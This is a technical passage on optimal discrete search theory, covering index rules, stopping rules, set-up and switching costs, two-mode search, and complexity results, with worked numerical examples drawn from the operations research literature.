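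The gap between the rule and the best plan is small when each look costs much less than the whole budget. Suppose the rule has spent $M'$ when the next look, with cost $c$ and index $\lambda$, no longer fits. Every look so far had an index of at least $\lambda$, so the probability of success is at least $\lambda M'$. A probability can't be greater than 1, so $\lambda$ is at most $1/M'$. The gap is at most $\lambda$ times the unspent budget, which is less than $c$, so the gap is less than $c/M'$. If the next look costs 1% of what the searcher has already spent, the rule's probability of success is within one percentage point of the best plan's.

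The rule can do very badly with a few expensive looks. Suppose that detection is perfect, one cell has a prior of 0.02 and costs 1, another has a prior of 0.98 and costs 100, and the budget is 100. The rule chooses the first cell because it has the higher index, which leaves too little for the second, so the search succeeds with probability 0.02 instead of 0.98. To guard against this, the searcher can compare the rule's plan with a single look in the first cell the rule chose that didn't fit the remaining budget, and use the better plan. The two plans' probabilities add up to at least Kadane's upper bound, so the better one achieves at least half the best possible probability. This assumes that any cell that costs more than the whole budget has already been removed.

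### A target that may not be there

So far we have assumed that the target is in one of the cells. If it might be in none of them, the searcher can add a cell for "elsewhere", as Pollock did. No look can find the target there, so this cell's detection probability and index are both zero. The order of looks in the other cells stays the same, but each failed look makes it more likely that the target is elsewhere.

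A searcher who never gives up now has an infinite expected cost, because with some probability the search never ends. Minimising expected cost alone would mean not searching at all. Chew therefore added a penalty for stopping without the target. Ross used a reward for finding it, and noted that a penalty of 100 for failure leads to the same decisions as a reward of 100 for success. This is because the searcher's final balance under the two systems always differs by exactly 100.

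Chew proved, for looks of equal cost, that the best plan either looks in a cell with the highest index or stops. Ross extended this to unequal costs, provided that the reward is the same in every cell. His argument uses the exchange of neighbouring looks from the previous section. If a plan ever looks in the cell with the highest index, the searcher can move that look to the front without loss. If the plan makes some looks but never one in that cell, its last look must be worth its cost, or the searcher would drop it. The cell with the highest index at the start has had no failed looks, so its index is still at least as high as that of the last look. A look there would also be worth its cost, so the searcher can add it and then move it to the front.

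The costs must be strictly positive. In one of Ross's examples, the target is in cell 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise in cell 2, and finding it in either cell earns a reward of 10. A look in cell 1 is free and finds the target half the time if it is there, while a look in cell 2 costs 1 and never misses. A free look has an infinite index as long as it has any chance of success, so a searcher following the rule stays in cell 1 forever and earns 1 on average. A searcher who takes several free looks and then looks in cell 2 earns almost 9.1 on average. Adding another free look before the switch always improves this plan slightly, so no optimal plan exists.

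### How far ahead to look before stopping

With a reward $R$, a look in cell $i$ has an expected return of $p_i' q_i R$, where $p_i'$ is the current probability. Ross shows that the searcher should never stop while some cell has

$$p_i' q_i R > c_i,$$

because one more look is then worth making even if the search ends straight afterwards. It might seem that the searcher should stop as soon as no cell passes this test. That is often nearly right, but a failed look can raise the other cells' probabilities enough to make later looks worth their cost.

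Suppose that in the three-cell example, the target has a 0.4 probability of being in none of the cells. The priors then fall to 0.30 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.12 for C. Finding the target is worth 32. The next table lists the looks in index order, and its last column gives the expected net value of a plan that ends after that look.

| Look | Cell | Probability that the search gets this far | Expected return per unit of cost | Net value if this is the last look |
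|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 1.000 | 3.07 | 2.072 |
| 2 | B | 0.904 | 1.91 | 3.720 |
| 3 | A | 0.796 | 1.21 | 4.212 |
| 4 | B | 0.706 | 0.98 | 4.182 |
| 5 | A | 0.663 | 1.01 | 4.210 |
| 6 | C | 0.600 | 1.02 | 4.225 |
| 7 | A | 0.581 | 0.81 | 3.894 |

After three failures, the best available look returns 0.98 per unit of cost, so a searcher who considers one look at a time stops. A plan for two more looks also falls short, by 0.002. The searcher has to consider three more looks to see that continuing is worthwhile, and the best plan stops after six looks in total. By then the probability that the target is elsewhere has risen from 0.40 to 0.69. Stopping after three looks loses only about 0.013 out of 4.225.

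The result also depends on being able to stop paying after a success. A searcher who had to choose and pay for all the looks in advance would make only the first two, because the third would add 2.88 to the expected reward but cost 3 even if an earlier look succeeded.

Under an $n$-look-ahead rule, the searcher works out the best plan that makes at most $n$ more looks, and stops if that plan has no positive value. Chew gave an inner and an outer bound on the *stopping region*, the set of current probabilities at which it is best to stop. The searcher should stop inside the inner bound and continue outside the outer one. For equal costs and a large enough penalty, the bounds are at most one look per cell apart. Chew also showed that a searcher who stops on reaching the outer bound loses no more than a fixed amount, however large the penalty is. In the example, the one-look test and the best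 plan are also one look per cell apart, although the costs are unequal.

In 1973 Chew returned to the problem with unequal costs in *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem*. He showed that with $m$ searchable cells, looking $m$ searches ahead gives the best stopping rule, provided the penalty meets a condition that doesn't depend on the priors.

Some condition of this kind is necessary. Ross gives an example with two cells, in which every look costs 50 and the target is worth 100. Cell 1 has a prior of 0.4 and perfect detection, while cell 2 has a prior of 0.6 and a detection probability of 0.65. One look in cell 1 loses 10 on average, and the best plan with two looks still loses 1. The best plan with three looks gains 2.15, and searching until the target is found gains about 3.85. If the look in cell 1 fails, the target must be in cell 2, where each further look has an expected return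 of 65 for a cost of 50. The searcher therefore has to consider what a failure would reveal when deciding whether to stop, even though this isn't needed to choose the order of looks.

Looking further ahead eventually removes the error. Ross proves that a plan limited to $n$ looks falls short of the best plan by at most $D^2/(n c_{\min})$, where $c_{\min}$ is the lowest cost of a look and $D$ is the reward minus $c_{\min}$. This bound is very loose. With a reward of 32 and a lowest cost of 1, it falls to 1 only when $n$ reaches 961.

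### When to continue until the target turns up

If the target is certainly in one of the cells, a large enough reward makes it right never to give up. Ross's condition is

$$\sum_i \frac{c_i}{q_i R} < 1.$$

If no single look were worth its cost, each cell's current probability would be at most $c_i/(q_i R)$. The probabilities would then add up to less than 1, which is impossible. The search is hardest when all the indices are equal, which Lidbetter identifies as a natural choice for an opponent hiding the target. In the original three-cell example, any reward above about 14.6 makes at least one look worth its cost. With a reward of 32, the searcher should therefore continue until success if the target is certainly in one of the cells, but stop after six failures if there is a 40% chance that it isn't.

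The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In Ross's two-cell example the sum is about 1.27, and continuing until success is still best. If $q_i R$ is less than $c_i$ in every cell, the searcher shouldn't start, because a look wouldn't be worth its cost even in a cell known to contain the target.

Unequal rewards make the problem harder. Ross proves only that the best plan either looks in a cell with the highest index or never looks in such a cell. In another of his examples, cell 1 has a prior of 3/4 and no reward, while cell 2 has a prior of 1/4 and a reward of 210. Detection is perfect, and a look costs 5 in cell 1 and 10 in cell 2. Searching cell 1 first gains 45 on average, while going straight to cell 2 gains 42.5. The searcher can't earn anything in cell 1, but finding the target there avoids paying 10 for a useless look in cell 2. If a look in cell 1 also costs 10, cell 1 still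 has the higher index, but the searcher should look only in cell 2.

Iida (1984), in *Optimal Search and Stop in Continuous Search Process*, studied a version in which the searcher can divide effort as finely as they like. With equal rewards, the simple test is exact in this version, and the searcher stops when the expected return on the next small amount of effort falls to its cost. With unequal rewards, the test can still fail. In one of Iida's examples, no box initially returns more than 0.98 per unit of cost, but the best plan is to search until the target is found, because failing to find it in the box with the smaller reward makes it more likely to be in the box with the larger one. Iida wrote that nobody had yet found explicit optimal plans for the general problem with discrete looks, even with two boxes.

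Some searchers find it easier to choose a required probability of detection than to put a value on the target. Tatsuno and Kisi (1982), in *ILA Stopping Rules for a Search with Uncertain Sensor Capability*, minimize the expected search time under such a requirement when the object may be absent and the sensor's quality is uncertain. The best stopping rule has the same form as the one for net value, so a required probability implies a value for the target. In one example, the object is in the area with probability 0.5, so no plan can have a higher probability of detection than that. Raising the required probability from 0.436 to 0.493 increases the expected search time from 1.2 to 4.2 units, and raising it to 0.499 increases the time to 13.3 units.

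## When cost or detection probability changes from look to look

So far, every look in a cell has had the same cost and the same detection probability. In practice, the first look often differs from later ones. A locked storeroom, for example, needs a locksmith before the first look but not before later ones. The detection probability can also change, as when a search dog tires or a technician learns the layout of a machine.

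Let the $j$th look in cell $i$ cost $c_{ij}$, and let $q_{ij}$ be the probability that it finds a target that is in the cell and that the earlier looks there missed. Judged from the start, the probability that this look finds the target is

$$\pi_{ij} = p_i\,(1-q_{i1})(1-q_{i2})\cdots(1-q_{i,j-1})\,q_{ij},$$

and its ratio of probability to cost is $\pi_{ij}/c_{ij}$. If $q$ and $c$ never change, this is the index from the earlier sections.

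Kadane showed that his threshold result for fixed budgets still holds if the ratio never rises from one look in a cell to the next. As in Black's proof, this condition keeps each cell's looks in order, although when two of them have equal ratios, the searcher has to take the earlier one first.

This condition allows later looks to be somewhat better than earlier ones, because each failure makes the target less likely to be in the cell. The ratio doesn't rise as long as

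$$\frac{(1-q_{ij})\,q_{i,j+1}}{c_{i,j+1}} \le \frac{q_{ij}}{c_{ij}}.$$

If the first look has a detection probability of 0.3, a second look at the same cost can have a detection probability of up to 0.43. If every look has a detection probability of one half, the second look can cost as little as half what the first does.

### What goes wrong when the ratio rises

A set-up cost, which applies only to the first look in a cell, can easily break the condition. Suppose cell D has a prior of 0.4 and a detection probability of 0.5. The first look there costs 4, including a set-up cost of 3, and each later look costs 1.

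| Look in D | Cost | Probability of finding the target | Ratio for this look | Ratio for all looks so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.058 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.054 |

The only other cell, E, has a prior of 0.6, a detection probability of 0.55 and a cost of 6, so its first look has a ratio of 0.055. Ranking all the looks by ratio would put the second look in D before the first, which is impossible. A searcher who compares only the next look in each cell starts with E, because E's ratio of 0.055 is higher than D's 0.050. This searcher then looks twice in D, and the three looks have an expected cost of 9.15.

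Starting with the two looks in D and then going to E reduces the cost of the first three looks to 9.00. Both searchers continue in the same way afterwards, so the whole search costs about 13.2 instead of 13.35. Looking in D, then E, then D again would be worse, at 9.27, because the searcher would incur the set-up cost early and then delay the low-cost look that it made possible.

The loss is small here, but it can be unlimited. If the searcher treats the set-up as a separate step, that step has no chance of finding the target, so its ratio is zero. A searcher following the one-look rule never takes that step, never enters D, and has an infinite expected cost.

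### Comparing whole runs of looks

The remedy is to compare the best run of looks that each cell offers. After $m$ failed looks in cell $i$, its *block index* is

$$B_i(m) = \max_{n \ge 1} \frac{\pi_{i,m+1} + \cdots + \pi_{i,m+n}}{c_{i,m+1} + \cdots + c_{i,m+n}},$$

and the searcher looks next in the cell where this is highest. The run that achieves the maximum is the cell's best block. For D it consists of two looks with a block index of 0.06, which correctly puts D ahead of E.

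The searcher doesn't have to commit to the whole block in advance. After one failure in D, the set-up cost has been incurred and the block index rises to 0.10, so the searcher stays. After the second failure, the index drops to 0.05 and the searcher moves to E. Recomputing the index after each failure never gives the searcher a reason to leave a block partway through, because a block's ratio is a weighted average of the ratios of its opening part and the rest. If the opening part had a higher ratio than the block, it would have been the best block. Its ratio is therefore no higher than the block's, so the ratio of the rest is no lower.

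In *Optimal Detection Search* (1975), Kadane and Simon proved that an optimal plan can start with the block that has the highest ratio and finish it without interruption. The proof starts by exchanging two neighbouring runs of looks. If the first run has total probability $P$ and total cost $C$, and the second has $P'$ and $C'$, putting the first ahead of the second saves $C'P - CP'$. This is the earlier exchange formula with totals in place of single looks. For the block in D and one look in E, the saving is 6 × 0.3 − 5 × 0.33, or 0.15.

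A rival plan might instead scatter the looks of the best block among looks in other cells. Let $\lambda$ be the ratio of the best block, and let its $j$th look have probability $\pi_j$ and cost $c_j$. Suppose that the looks in other cells that come before this look have total cost $K_j$ and total probability $H_j$. Moving the whole block to the front then saves

$$\sum_j \left(\pi_j K_j - c_j H_j\right) \ge \sum_j K_j\left(\pi_j - \lambda c_j\right).$$

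The inequality holds because the looks in other cells form opening runs of those cells, and no opening run has a ratio above $\lambda$. On the right-hand side, each look in another cell contributes its cost times the sum of $\pi_j - \lambda c_j over the part of the block that comes after it. That part has a ratio of at least $\lambda$, so the contribution is never negative. Moving the block to the front therefore never raises the expected cost, and the same argument applies to the remaining looks.

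Kadane and Simon also adapted a 1973 method by M. R. Garey that finds the blocks by merging looks. Whenever a look has a higher ratio than the one before it in the same cell, the searcher merges the two and treats them as one. Once the ratios in each cell no longer rise, the searcher ranks the resulting looks in the usual way. In D, only the first two looks merge. Kadane's original condition is the special case in which every best block is a single look.

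The same method works when several cells share a set-up step. Suppose a searcher must check an entrance hall before any of the three rooms behind it. The hall has a probability of 0.05 and a cost of 2, for a ratio of 0.025. The rooms have ratios of 0.075 (0.15 for a cost of 2), 0.06 (0.18 for a cost of 3) and 0.04 (0.04 for a cost of 1). Merging the hall with the first room gives a ratio of 0.05. The second room's ratio is higher, so it joins them, raising the combined ratio to about 0.054. The third room's ratio is lower, so it stays separate. If every look has at most one immediate prerequisite, as here, merging produces an optimal plan. For arbitrary rules about which looks must precede which, Kadane and Simon (1977), in *Optimal Strategies for a Class of Constrained Sequential Problems*, gave an algorithm that can find every optimal plan and no others.

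### How much a set-up cost matters

A searcher can therefore handle a cost paid once per cell with an index, by adding it to the cost of the first look and comparing blocks. If the set-up cost is $s$ and the looks are otherwise identical, the first $n$ looks in a cell have the ratio

$$\frac{p\,(1-r^n)}{s+nc}.$$

The prior multiplies all these ratios equally, so it doesn't affect the best number of looks. The searcher can therefore work out the length of the block before choosing any priors.

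The one-look ratio is still enough, without blocks, if $s$ is at most $cq/r$. This limit is the cost of nine looks when the detection probability is 0.9, and one-ninth the cost of one look when it is 0.1. Set-up costs therefore matter most for unreliable methods, which need many looks to make the set-up worthwhile. If D had a detection probability of 0.1 and the same costs, its best block would be seven looks long.

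All of this assumes that the searcher incurs the set-up cost only once. If the searcher incurred it again on every return to the cell, the cell's index would depend on which cell the searcher had just searched, and *Discrete Sequential Search with Positive Switch Cost* conjectures that this problem has no easy rule.

### When there is no best sequence

With constant costs and detection probabilities, some plan always has a finite expected cost, and an optimal plan always exists. Neither is guaranteed if the costs or probabilities can change from look to look. Suppose the detection probabilities of successive looks in a cell are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Even infinitely many looks then find a target in that cell only half the time. Or suppose there is only one cell, each look finds the target with probability one half, and each look costs twice as much as the last. The chance of needing each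 further look halves while its cost doubles, so every look adds the same amount to the expected cost, making it infinite.

Kadane gave an example in which the expected cost can be finite but no optimal sequence exists. The target is equally likely to be in either of two cells. In the first cell, the $j$th look has a ratio of $1 + 1/j$, and the infinitely many looks together cost less than half a unit. In the second, every look costs 1 and has a ratio of at most 1/4. Every look in the first cell should therefore come before any look in the second, but a searcher who follows this order never reaches the second cell. Switching later is always slightly better, as with the free looks in Ross's example.

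A searcher with a fixed budget doesn't have this difficulty, because they only need to choose a set of looks. With a large enough budget, the best set in Kadane's example includes all the looks in the first cell and some in the second. Kadane showed that when the ratios strictly decrease within each cell, a complete sequence in index order exists exactly when the ratios approach the same limit in every cell. They do so whenever every look costs at least some fixed positive amount, because all the ratios then approach zero. Since the costs of real looks don't approach zero, the example is mostly of theoretical interest.

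*The Discrete Sequential Search Problem with Nonrandom Cost and Overlook Probabilities* (Wegener, 1980) removed the assumption of falling ratios. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a plan with finite expected cost to exist and for an optimal plan to exist, and a procedure for constructing one. *The construction of an optimal distribution of search effort* (Wegener, 1981) did the same for effort that the searcher can divide as finely as they like. Earlier solutions to that problem had assumed diminishing returns.

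Rising ratios also complicate fixed budgets, because the best plan may stop partway through a block. Suppose the searcher has 10 units to spend in the example with D and E. The two-look block in D costs 5, which leaves too little for E. Spending the remaining 5 on D gives seven looks there in total and finds the target with probability about 0.397. One look in each cell also costs 10 but finds the target with probability 0.53, although it skips the low-cost second look in D. Wegener (1982), in *The discrete search problem and the construction of optimal allocations*, proved that a best plan exists for this budget problem and gave an algorithm to find it. When the costs are small whole numbers, the dynamic programming method from the previous section also works, because it covers every possible number of looks in each cell.

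### A fast and a slow way to look

Sometimes the searcher can choose how to look as well as where. In *Fast or Slow*, Clarkson, Glazebrook and Lin (2018) studied cells with two search modes. For example, a bomb squad might use a dog, which is fast, or a metal detector, which is slower but more likely to find the bomb. The fast mode has detection probability $q_f$ and cost $c_f$. The slow mode's values, $q_s$ and $c_s$, are both higher.

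If the searcher decides in advance which mode to use for each successive look in a cell, the block index gives the best order for visiting the cells. The difficulty is choosing the modes. Clarkson and colleagues found two conditions under which a cell needs only one:

- The searcher can always use the slow mode if $q_s/c_s \ge q_f/c_f$.
- The searcher can always use the fast mode if $(1-q_s)\,q_f/c_f \ge q_s/c_s$.

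The slow mode is better even when the two ratios are equal because repeated fast looks overlap. Each fast look is like a slow sweep of a random part of the cell, so repeated fast looks cover some parts twice before covering others at all, while a slow look covers every part once. The second condition is stricter and requires the fast mode to be better value even right after a failed slow look. Under the distribution that Clarkson and colleagues used to generate test problems, half of all cells meet the first condition, 17% meet the second and 33% meet neither.

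In these remaining cells, the mode with the higher ratio $q/c$ would be best if the target were certainly in the cell. Otherwise it may not be, because the searcher also wants to rule the cell out quickly and move on. Suppose the fast mode finds the target with probability 0.4 at a cost of 1, and the slow mode with probability 0.64 at a cost of 1.7. The fast mode has a slightly higher ratio, 0.40 against 0.38. However, one failed slow look reduces the cell's weight to 36% of what it was, while failed fast looks reduce it only to about 42% per 1.7 units of cost.

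Clarkson and colleagues worked out the optimal plan when there is one such cell and a second cell with a single mode and perfect detection. Applying their formulas to these numbers shows that the best mode for the first cell can depend on the cost of a look in the second. If the cells are equally likely and a look in the second costs 5, the best plan is one slow look in the first cell, then a look in the second, then fast looks in the first. Its expected cost is 5.55, against 5.65 for the best plan that uses only fast looks. If a look in the second cell costs 3 instead, the best plan starts with a fast look. The first cell is the same in both cases, so no index calculated from that cell alone could choose the right mode in both.

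Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain why the index rule can fail when an arm offers a choice of actions. In an ordinary bandit, the alternatives affect only whether the player should stay with an arm. With a choice of actions, the best action within the arm can also depend on the alternatives. The general class of such problems is NP-hard, so a fast exact method for the whole class is unlikely, though this doesn't prove that two-mode search is equally hard. The index rule remains optimal under Peter Whittle's condition that the best action in an arm doesn't depend on what the alternatives are worth.

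For the cells that meet neither condition, Clarkson and colleagues tested four approximate rules. The simplest uses the mode with the higher $q/c$, which is always the fast one in these cells. Two others compare plans that keep each cell to a single mode. One checks every combination of modes, and the other checks a short list. The fourth rule uses the fast mode when the cell's current probability is above a threshold. Below the threshold, it tries both a fast and a slow version of the plan.

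The threshold depends on the fast mode's advantage in $q/c$, which matters if the target is in the cell, relative to the slow mode's advantage in ruling the cell out, which matters if the target is elsewhere. In the example, these advantages are about 6% and 18%, and the threshold is 0.74. If the first cell's prior is 0.8 and a look in the second costs 5, following the rule gives one fast look and two slow ones in the first cell before moving to the second, which is optimal.

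The next table shows how far each rule's expected cost exceeded the best value when no cell met either condition. The eight-cell results are for equal priors.

| Rule | Plans compared with eight cells | Two cells: average | Two cells: 99th percentile | Eight cells: average | Eight cells: 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher $q/c$ | 1 | 0.403% | 7.05% | 2.24% | 6.70% |
| Short list of one-mode plans | 9 | 0.036% | 1.00% | 0.104% | 0.648% |
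| All one-mode plans | 256 | 0.029% | 0.839% | 0.004% | 0.028% |
| Threshold | up to 256 | 0.007% | 0.196% | 0.004% | 0.026% |

With more cells, each one is less likely to contain the target, so ruling cells out matters more and the simplest rule does worse. Clarkson and colleagues compared the rules with near-exact optimal values for two cells. They could not compute exact values for eight cells, so they compared each rule with the best plan found by any of the four rules or by a million simulation runs with random sequences of modes. The rules' true gaps from the optimum for eight cells could therefore be somewhat larger.

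The short list does almost as well as checking every combination and needs far less computation. A searcher can also skip the comparison and use one mode in each cell, with a guaranteed limit on the extra cost. If the slow mode's $q/c$ would have to rise by 6.25% to meet the first condition, as in the example, using only the slow mode in that cell gives a cost at most 6.25% above that of the best plan, provided that the other cells have only one mode or meet one of the two conditions.

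## Switching costs between cells

A *switching cost* applies every time the searcher moves from one cell to another, whereas a set-up cost applies only once per cell. A rescue team incurs a switching cost when it drives between sites, and an auditor may incur one when moving their tools to a different layer. Even a small switching cost can change the best order of looks, and no index calculated from each cell separately can always find that order.

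Both proofs of the index rule fail because the cost of a look now depends on where the previous look was. In the exchange argument, swapping two neighbouring looks also changes the moves before and after the pair, so the better order depends on the looks around it. Suppose the searcher has just looked in cell 1 and will look in cell 2 after the pair. Looking in 2 and then 1 in between takes three moves, while looking in 1 and then 2 takes one. If the searcher instead comes from cell 2 and goes on to cell 1, the two move counts are reversed.

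### Two cells and a cost for each move

Take the earlier example with two equally likely cells, a detection probability of one half and a cost of 1 per look. Each move between the cells now costs $s$, and the searcher can start in either cell for free. As before, the expected cost is the sum of each cost times the probability that the search gets that far. After $m_1$ failures in cell 1 and $m_2$ in cell 2, this probability is

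$$\frac{1}{2}\left(2^{-m_1} + 2^{-m_2}\right).$$

A searcher who alternates (1, 2, 1, 2, ...) reaches successive looks with probability 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.375, 0.25 and so on. These probabilities add up to 3.5, the expected number of looks. Every look except the first needs a move, so the expected number of moves is 2.5 and the expected total is $3.5 + 2.5s$.

The searcher can also break ties differently and still follow the index rule, for example with the order 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2, .... The searcher reaches each look with the same probability as before, but moves only before the second look, the fourth, the sixth and so on. The expected number of moves is therefore 0.75 + 0.375 + 0.1875 + ... = 1.5, and the total is $3.5 + 1.5s$. No order that follows the index rule does better, because the first and second looks must include both cells, as must the third and fourth, and so on, and each of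 these pairs requires a move.

Another plan breaks the rule. The searcher looks twice in cell 1, four times in cell 2, four times in cell 1, and so on in blocks of four. The first two looks contribute 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 to the expected cost. The first block of four contributes 0.625 + 0.375 + 0.25 + 0.1875 = 1.4375, and each later block contributes a quarter as much as the one before. Hence

$$\text{looks: } 1.75 + \frac{1.4375}{1 - 1/4} \approx 3.667, \qquad \text{moves: } \frac{0.625}{1 - 1/4} \approx 0.833.$$

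The total is about $3.667 + 0.833s$. Compared with the best order under the index rule, this plan has an expected look cost 0.167 higher but makes 0.667 fewer moves on average, so its total expected cost is lower when $s$ exceeds 0.25.

Larger switching costs call for longer blocks. The searcher should never leave a cell that is at least as likely as the other one. Taking their next look in that cell before leaving would put a look with an equal or higher index first, and would also delay the moves. Because the two cells are identical, the best plan is to move whenever the current cell has had $a$ more failures than the other, for some whole number $a$. This means $a$ looks in the first cell followed by alternating blocks of $2a$, and the expected cost is

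$$2 + \frac{a}{2} + \frac{a}{2^a - 1} + s\,\frac{2^a + 1}{2(2^a - 1)}.$$

| Looks in first block | Looks in each later block | Expected cost of looks | Expected moves | Best when $s$ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.500 | 1.500 | below 0.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.667 | 0.833 | 0.25 to 1.375 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.929 | 0.643 | 1.375 to 4.44 |
| 4 | 8 | 4.267 | 0.567 | 4.44 to 11.47 |

If a move costs as much as five looks, the expected cost is 16 for strict alternation, 11 for the best order under the index rule, and 7.1 for the best plan overall. The expected number of moves can't fall below 0.5, because half the time the target isn't in the cell where the searcher starts.

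### Why no index for single cells can work

The two-cell example does not rule out a more complicated index that includes the cost of moving, but an example based on *Search Problem with Two Levels of Examination Costs* (Kikuta, 2008) does. Kikuta imagines a search for traces of a lost ship, in which patrol boats are enough for some regions but others also need helicopters. The cells therefore form two groups with different costs per look, and moving between groups costs more than moving within one. Detection is perfect, so each cell needs only one look.

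Suppose cells 1 and 2 need helicopters and cells 3 and 4 don't. A move costs 1 within a group and 2 between groups, and reaching the first cell is free.

| Cell | Prior probability | Cost of a look | Index without moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 2.2 | 0.182 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 2.2 | 0.091 |
| 3 | 0.267 | 1 | 0.267 |
| 4 | 0.133 | 1 | 0.133 |

Within a group, the searcher should always take the more likely cell first, which leaves six possible orders. Kikuta's formulas give these expected costs:

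| Order | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4, 2 | 5.51 |
| 3, 1, 2, 4 | 5.55 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5.59 |
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | 5.63 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4 | 5.80 |
| 3, 1, 4, 2 | 5.92 |

The ordinary index rule gives the order 3, 1, 4, 2, the worst of the six orders, because the searcher changes groups at every step. A searcher who adds the cost of the next move to the cost of each look follows the order 3, 1, 2, 4, which is within 1% of the best.

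If cell 4 is removed, the best order of the remaining cells is 3, 1, 2, so the searcher should start with cell 3 instead of cell 1. Cells 1 and 3 and the searcher's starting position are unchanged. An index calculated from each cell alone would therefore rank cells 1 and 3 the same way in both cases, and would be wrong in at least one. When cell 4 is present, it is worth delaying cell 3 because the searcher can then examine cells 3 and 4 on one visit to their group.

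Kikuta found conditions that every optimal order must satisfy, and they compare whole runs of cells. Suppose the searcher leaves the helicopter group, examines $y$ cells in the other group, and then returns. If $t$ is the cost of a move within a group, $s$ the cost of a move between groups, and $h$ and $\ell$ the higher and lower costs of a look, this detour can be optimal only if

$$\frac{\text{total prior of the } y \text{ cells}}{2(s - t) + y(t + \ell)} > \frac{\text{prior of the next helicopter cell}}{t + h}.$$

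The denominator on the left is the extra cost of the detour, including the trip back. A similar condition requires the last helicopter cell before the detour to be worth examining first. Together, Kikuta's conditions imply that the searcher should never leave a group temporarily if the next cell in that group is as likely as the one just examined. If all cells within each group are equally likely, the searcher should therefore finish one group before starting the other.

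An index does work in the special case where every move costs the same and each cell needs only one look, because every look after the first then requires exactly one move. The searcher can add the switching cost to every look and rank the cells by $p/(s + c)$. The difficulty arises when moves have unequal costs, or when repeated looks cost less if the searcher stays in the same cell.

### Searching both sides of a starting point

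Many searches take place along a line, such as a road or a bookshelf. In *A One-Dimensional Search with Traveling Cost*, Kikuta (1990) studied a searcher who starts in the middle of a row with $n$ cells on each side. Examining the cell that holds the target always finds it. The prior probabilities are the same on both sides and never increase with distance from the centre. Moving one cell costs 1, and examining a cell costs $c$.

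Without travel costs, the index rule takes the cells in order of distance. With the fewest crossings, the searcher examines cell 1 on the left, cells 1 and 2 on the right, cells 2 and 3 on the left, and so on. This is the same pattern as the order 1, 2, 2, 1, 1 in the earlier two-cell example. Kikuta compared it with plans that go farther out before turning back, for priors that fall steadily with distance. With ten cells on each side, some of the best plans are:

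| Cost of examining a cell | Best plan |
|---|---|
| below 0.4 | left 1–7, right 1–10, left 8–10 |
| 1.87 to 4.89 | left 1–5, right 1–9, left 6–10, right 10 |
| 4.89 to 11.33 | left 1–4, right 1–8, left 5–10, right 9–10 |
| above 322 | the index order with the fewest crossings |

The index order is best only when examining a cell costs more than 322 times as much as moving one cell along. With 30 cells on each side, this threshold rises to 8,358. It is high because neighbouring cells have similar priors, which means examining them slightly out of order does little harm, while each late crossing takes the searcher past many cells already examined.

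The index order can still be close to the best plan when examination costs are much lower. With five cells on each side, Kikuta's formulas give the index order an expected cost of 13.5 when $c$ is 1, compared with 11.27 for the best plan. When $c$ is 10, the expected costs are 51.0 and 49.67, a difference of less than 3%.

Even when looks are free, going all the way to one end first isn't always best. In the first row of the table, the searcher turns back after seven cells because the last three on the left are too unlikely to justify delaying the search of the likely cells on the right. Kikuta considered only plans that examine each side from the centre outwards, and found the best ones with dynamic programming.

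### Exact plans for the general problem

With imperfect detection, the searcher may need to return to a cell any number of times, so there are infinitely many possible search orders. In *Discrete Sequential Search with Positive Switch Cost* (1982), Lössner and Wegener studied the general case, in which the switching cost can depend on both the cell the searcher leaves and the cell they enter.

They gave necessary and sufficient conditions for an optimal plan to exist that is *ultimately periodic*, meaning that it repeats the same cycle of looks after an opening phase. They also found upper limits on the lengths of the opening phase and the cycle, so when such a plan exists, the searcher can find it by comparing finitely many candidates.

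The best plans in the two-cell example have this form. At $s = 1$, for instance, the opening phase is two looks in cell 1, and the cycle is four looks in cell 2 followed by four in cell 1. Each cycle divides both cells' weights by 16 and returns the searcher to cell 1, so the searcher faces the same decision with the same odds.

Although the number of candidates is finite, Chakraborty and colleagues describe the resulting algorithm as impractical because its running time is doubly exponential. If the number of steps were $2^{2^n}$ for $n$ cells, five cells would need about 4 billion steps and six cells about 18 billion billion. Lössner and Wegener also derived critical numbers that can sometimes determine which cell to search next, but Kikuta found them inefficient for the special case of a line.

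Wegener (1985), in *Optimal search with positive switch cost is NP-hard*, gave a reason to doubt that a fast exact method exists. A method is fast here if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which anyone can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem or proved that none exists.

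The usual way to prove that a problem is NP-hard is a *reduction*, which translates every case of a known hard problem into a case of the new one. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, Wegener used the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. The search problem remains hard even if every cell has the same overlook probability and every look has the same cost. A reduction from the travelling salesman problem needs moves with different costs, because all tours of the same cities are equally long if every move costs the same. It therefore doesn't show that a search with one fixed switching cost is hard.

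Trummel and Weisinger (1986), in *The Complexity of the Optimal Searcher Path Problem*, proved similar results for a searcher moving along a path. Their reduction starts from the Hamiltonian path problem, which is to decide whether some route through a network visits every point exactly once.

Suppose there are $n$ equally likely cells, detection is perfect, and the searcher looks in one cell per minute and must move to a neighbouring cell after each look. Being certain of finding the target within $n$ minutes requires a route that visits every cell exactly once, and so does getting the average search time down to $(n+1)/2$ minutes. Deciding whether such a route exists is the Hamiltonian path problem, so anyone who could quickly solve either search problem could also quickly solve that one.

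These results concern the hardest cases as the number of cells grows. Small problems and problems with a special structure, such as cells along a line, can still be solved exactly in practice. *An Optimal Branch-and-Bound Procedure for the Constrained Path, Moving Target Search Problem* uses branch and bound for a path-constrained search in which the target also moves. This method builds plans step by step and discards any partial plan that can't lead to a better result than one already found.

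### Travel within a fixed budget

A searcher with a fixed budget never needs to return to a cell, as Chakraborty and colleagues prove for their search robot. Since the order of the looks doesn't affect its probability of success, the robot can make all its looks at a point during its first visit. Skipping the later visits can't lengthen the route, because going straight from one point to another is never longer than going through a third.

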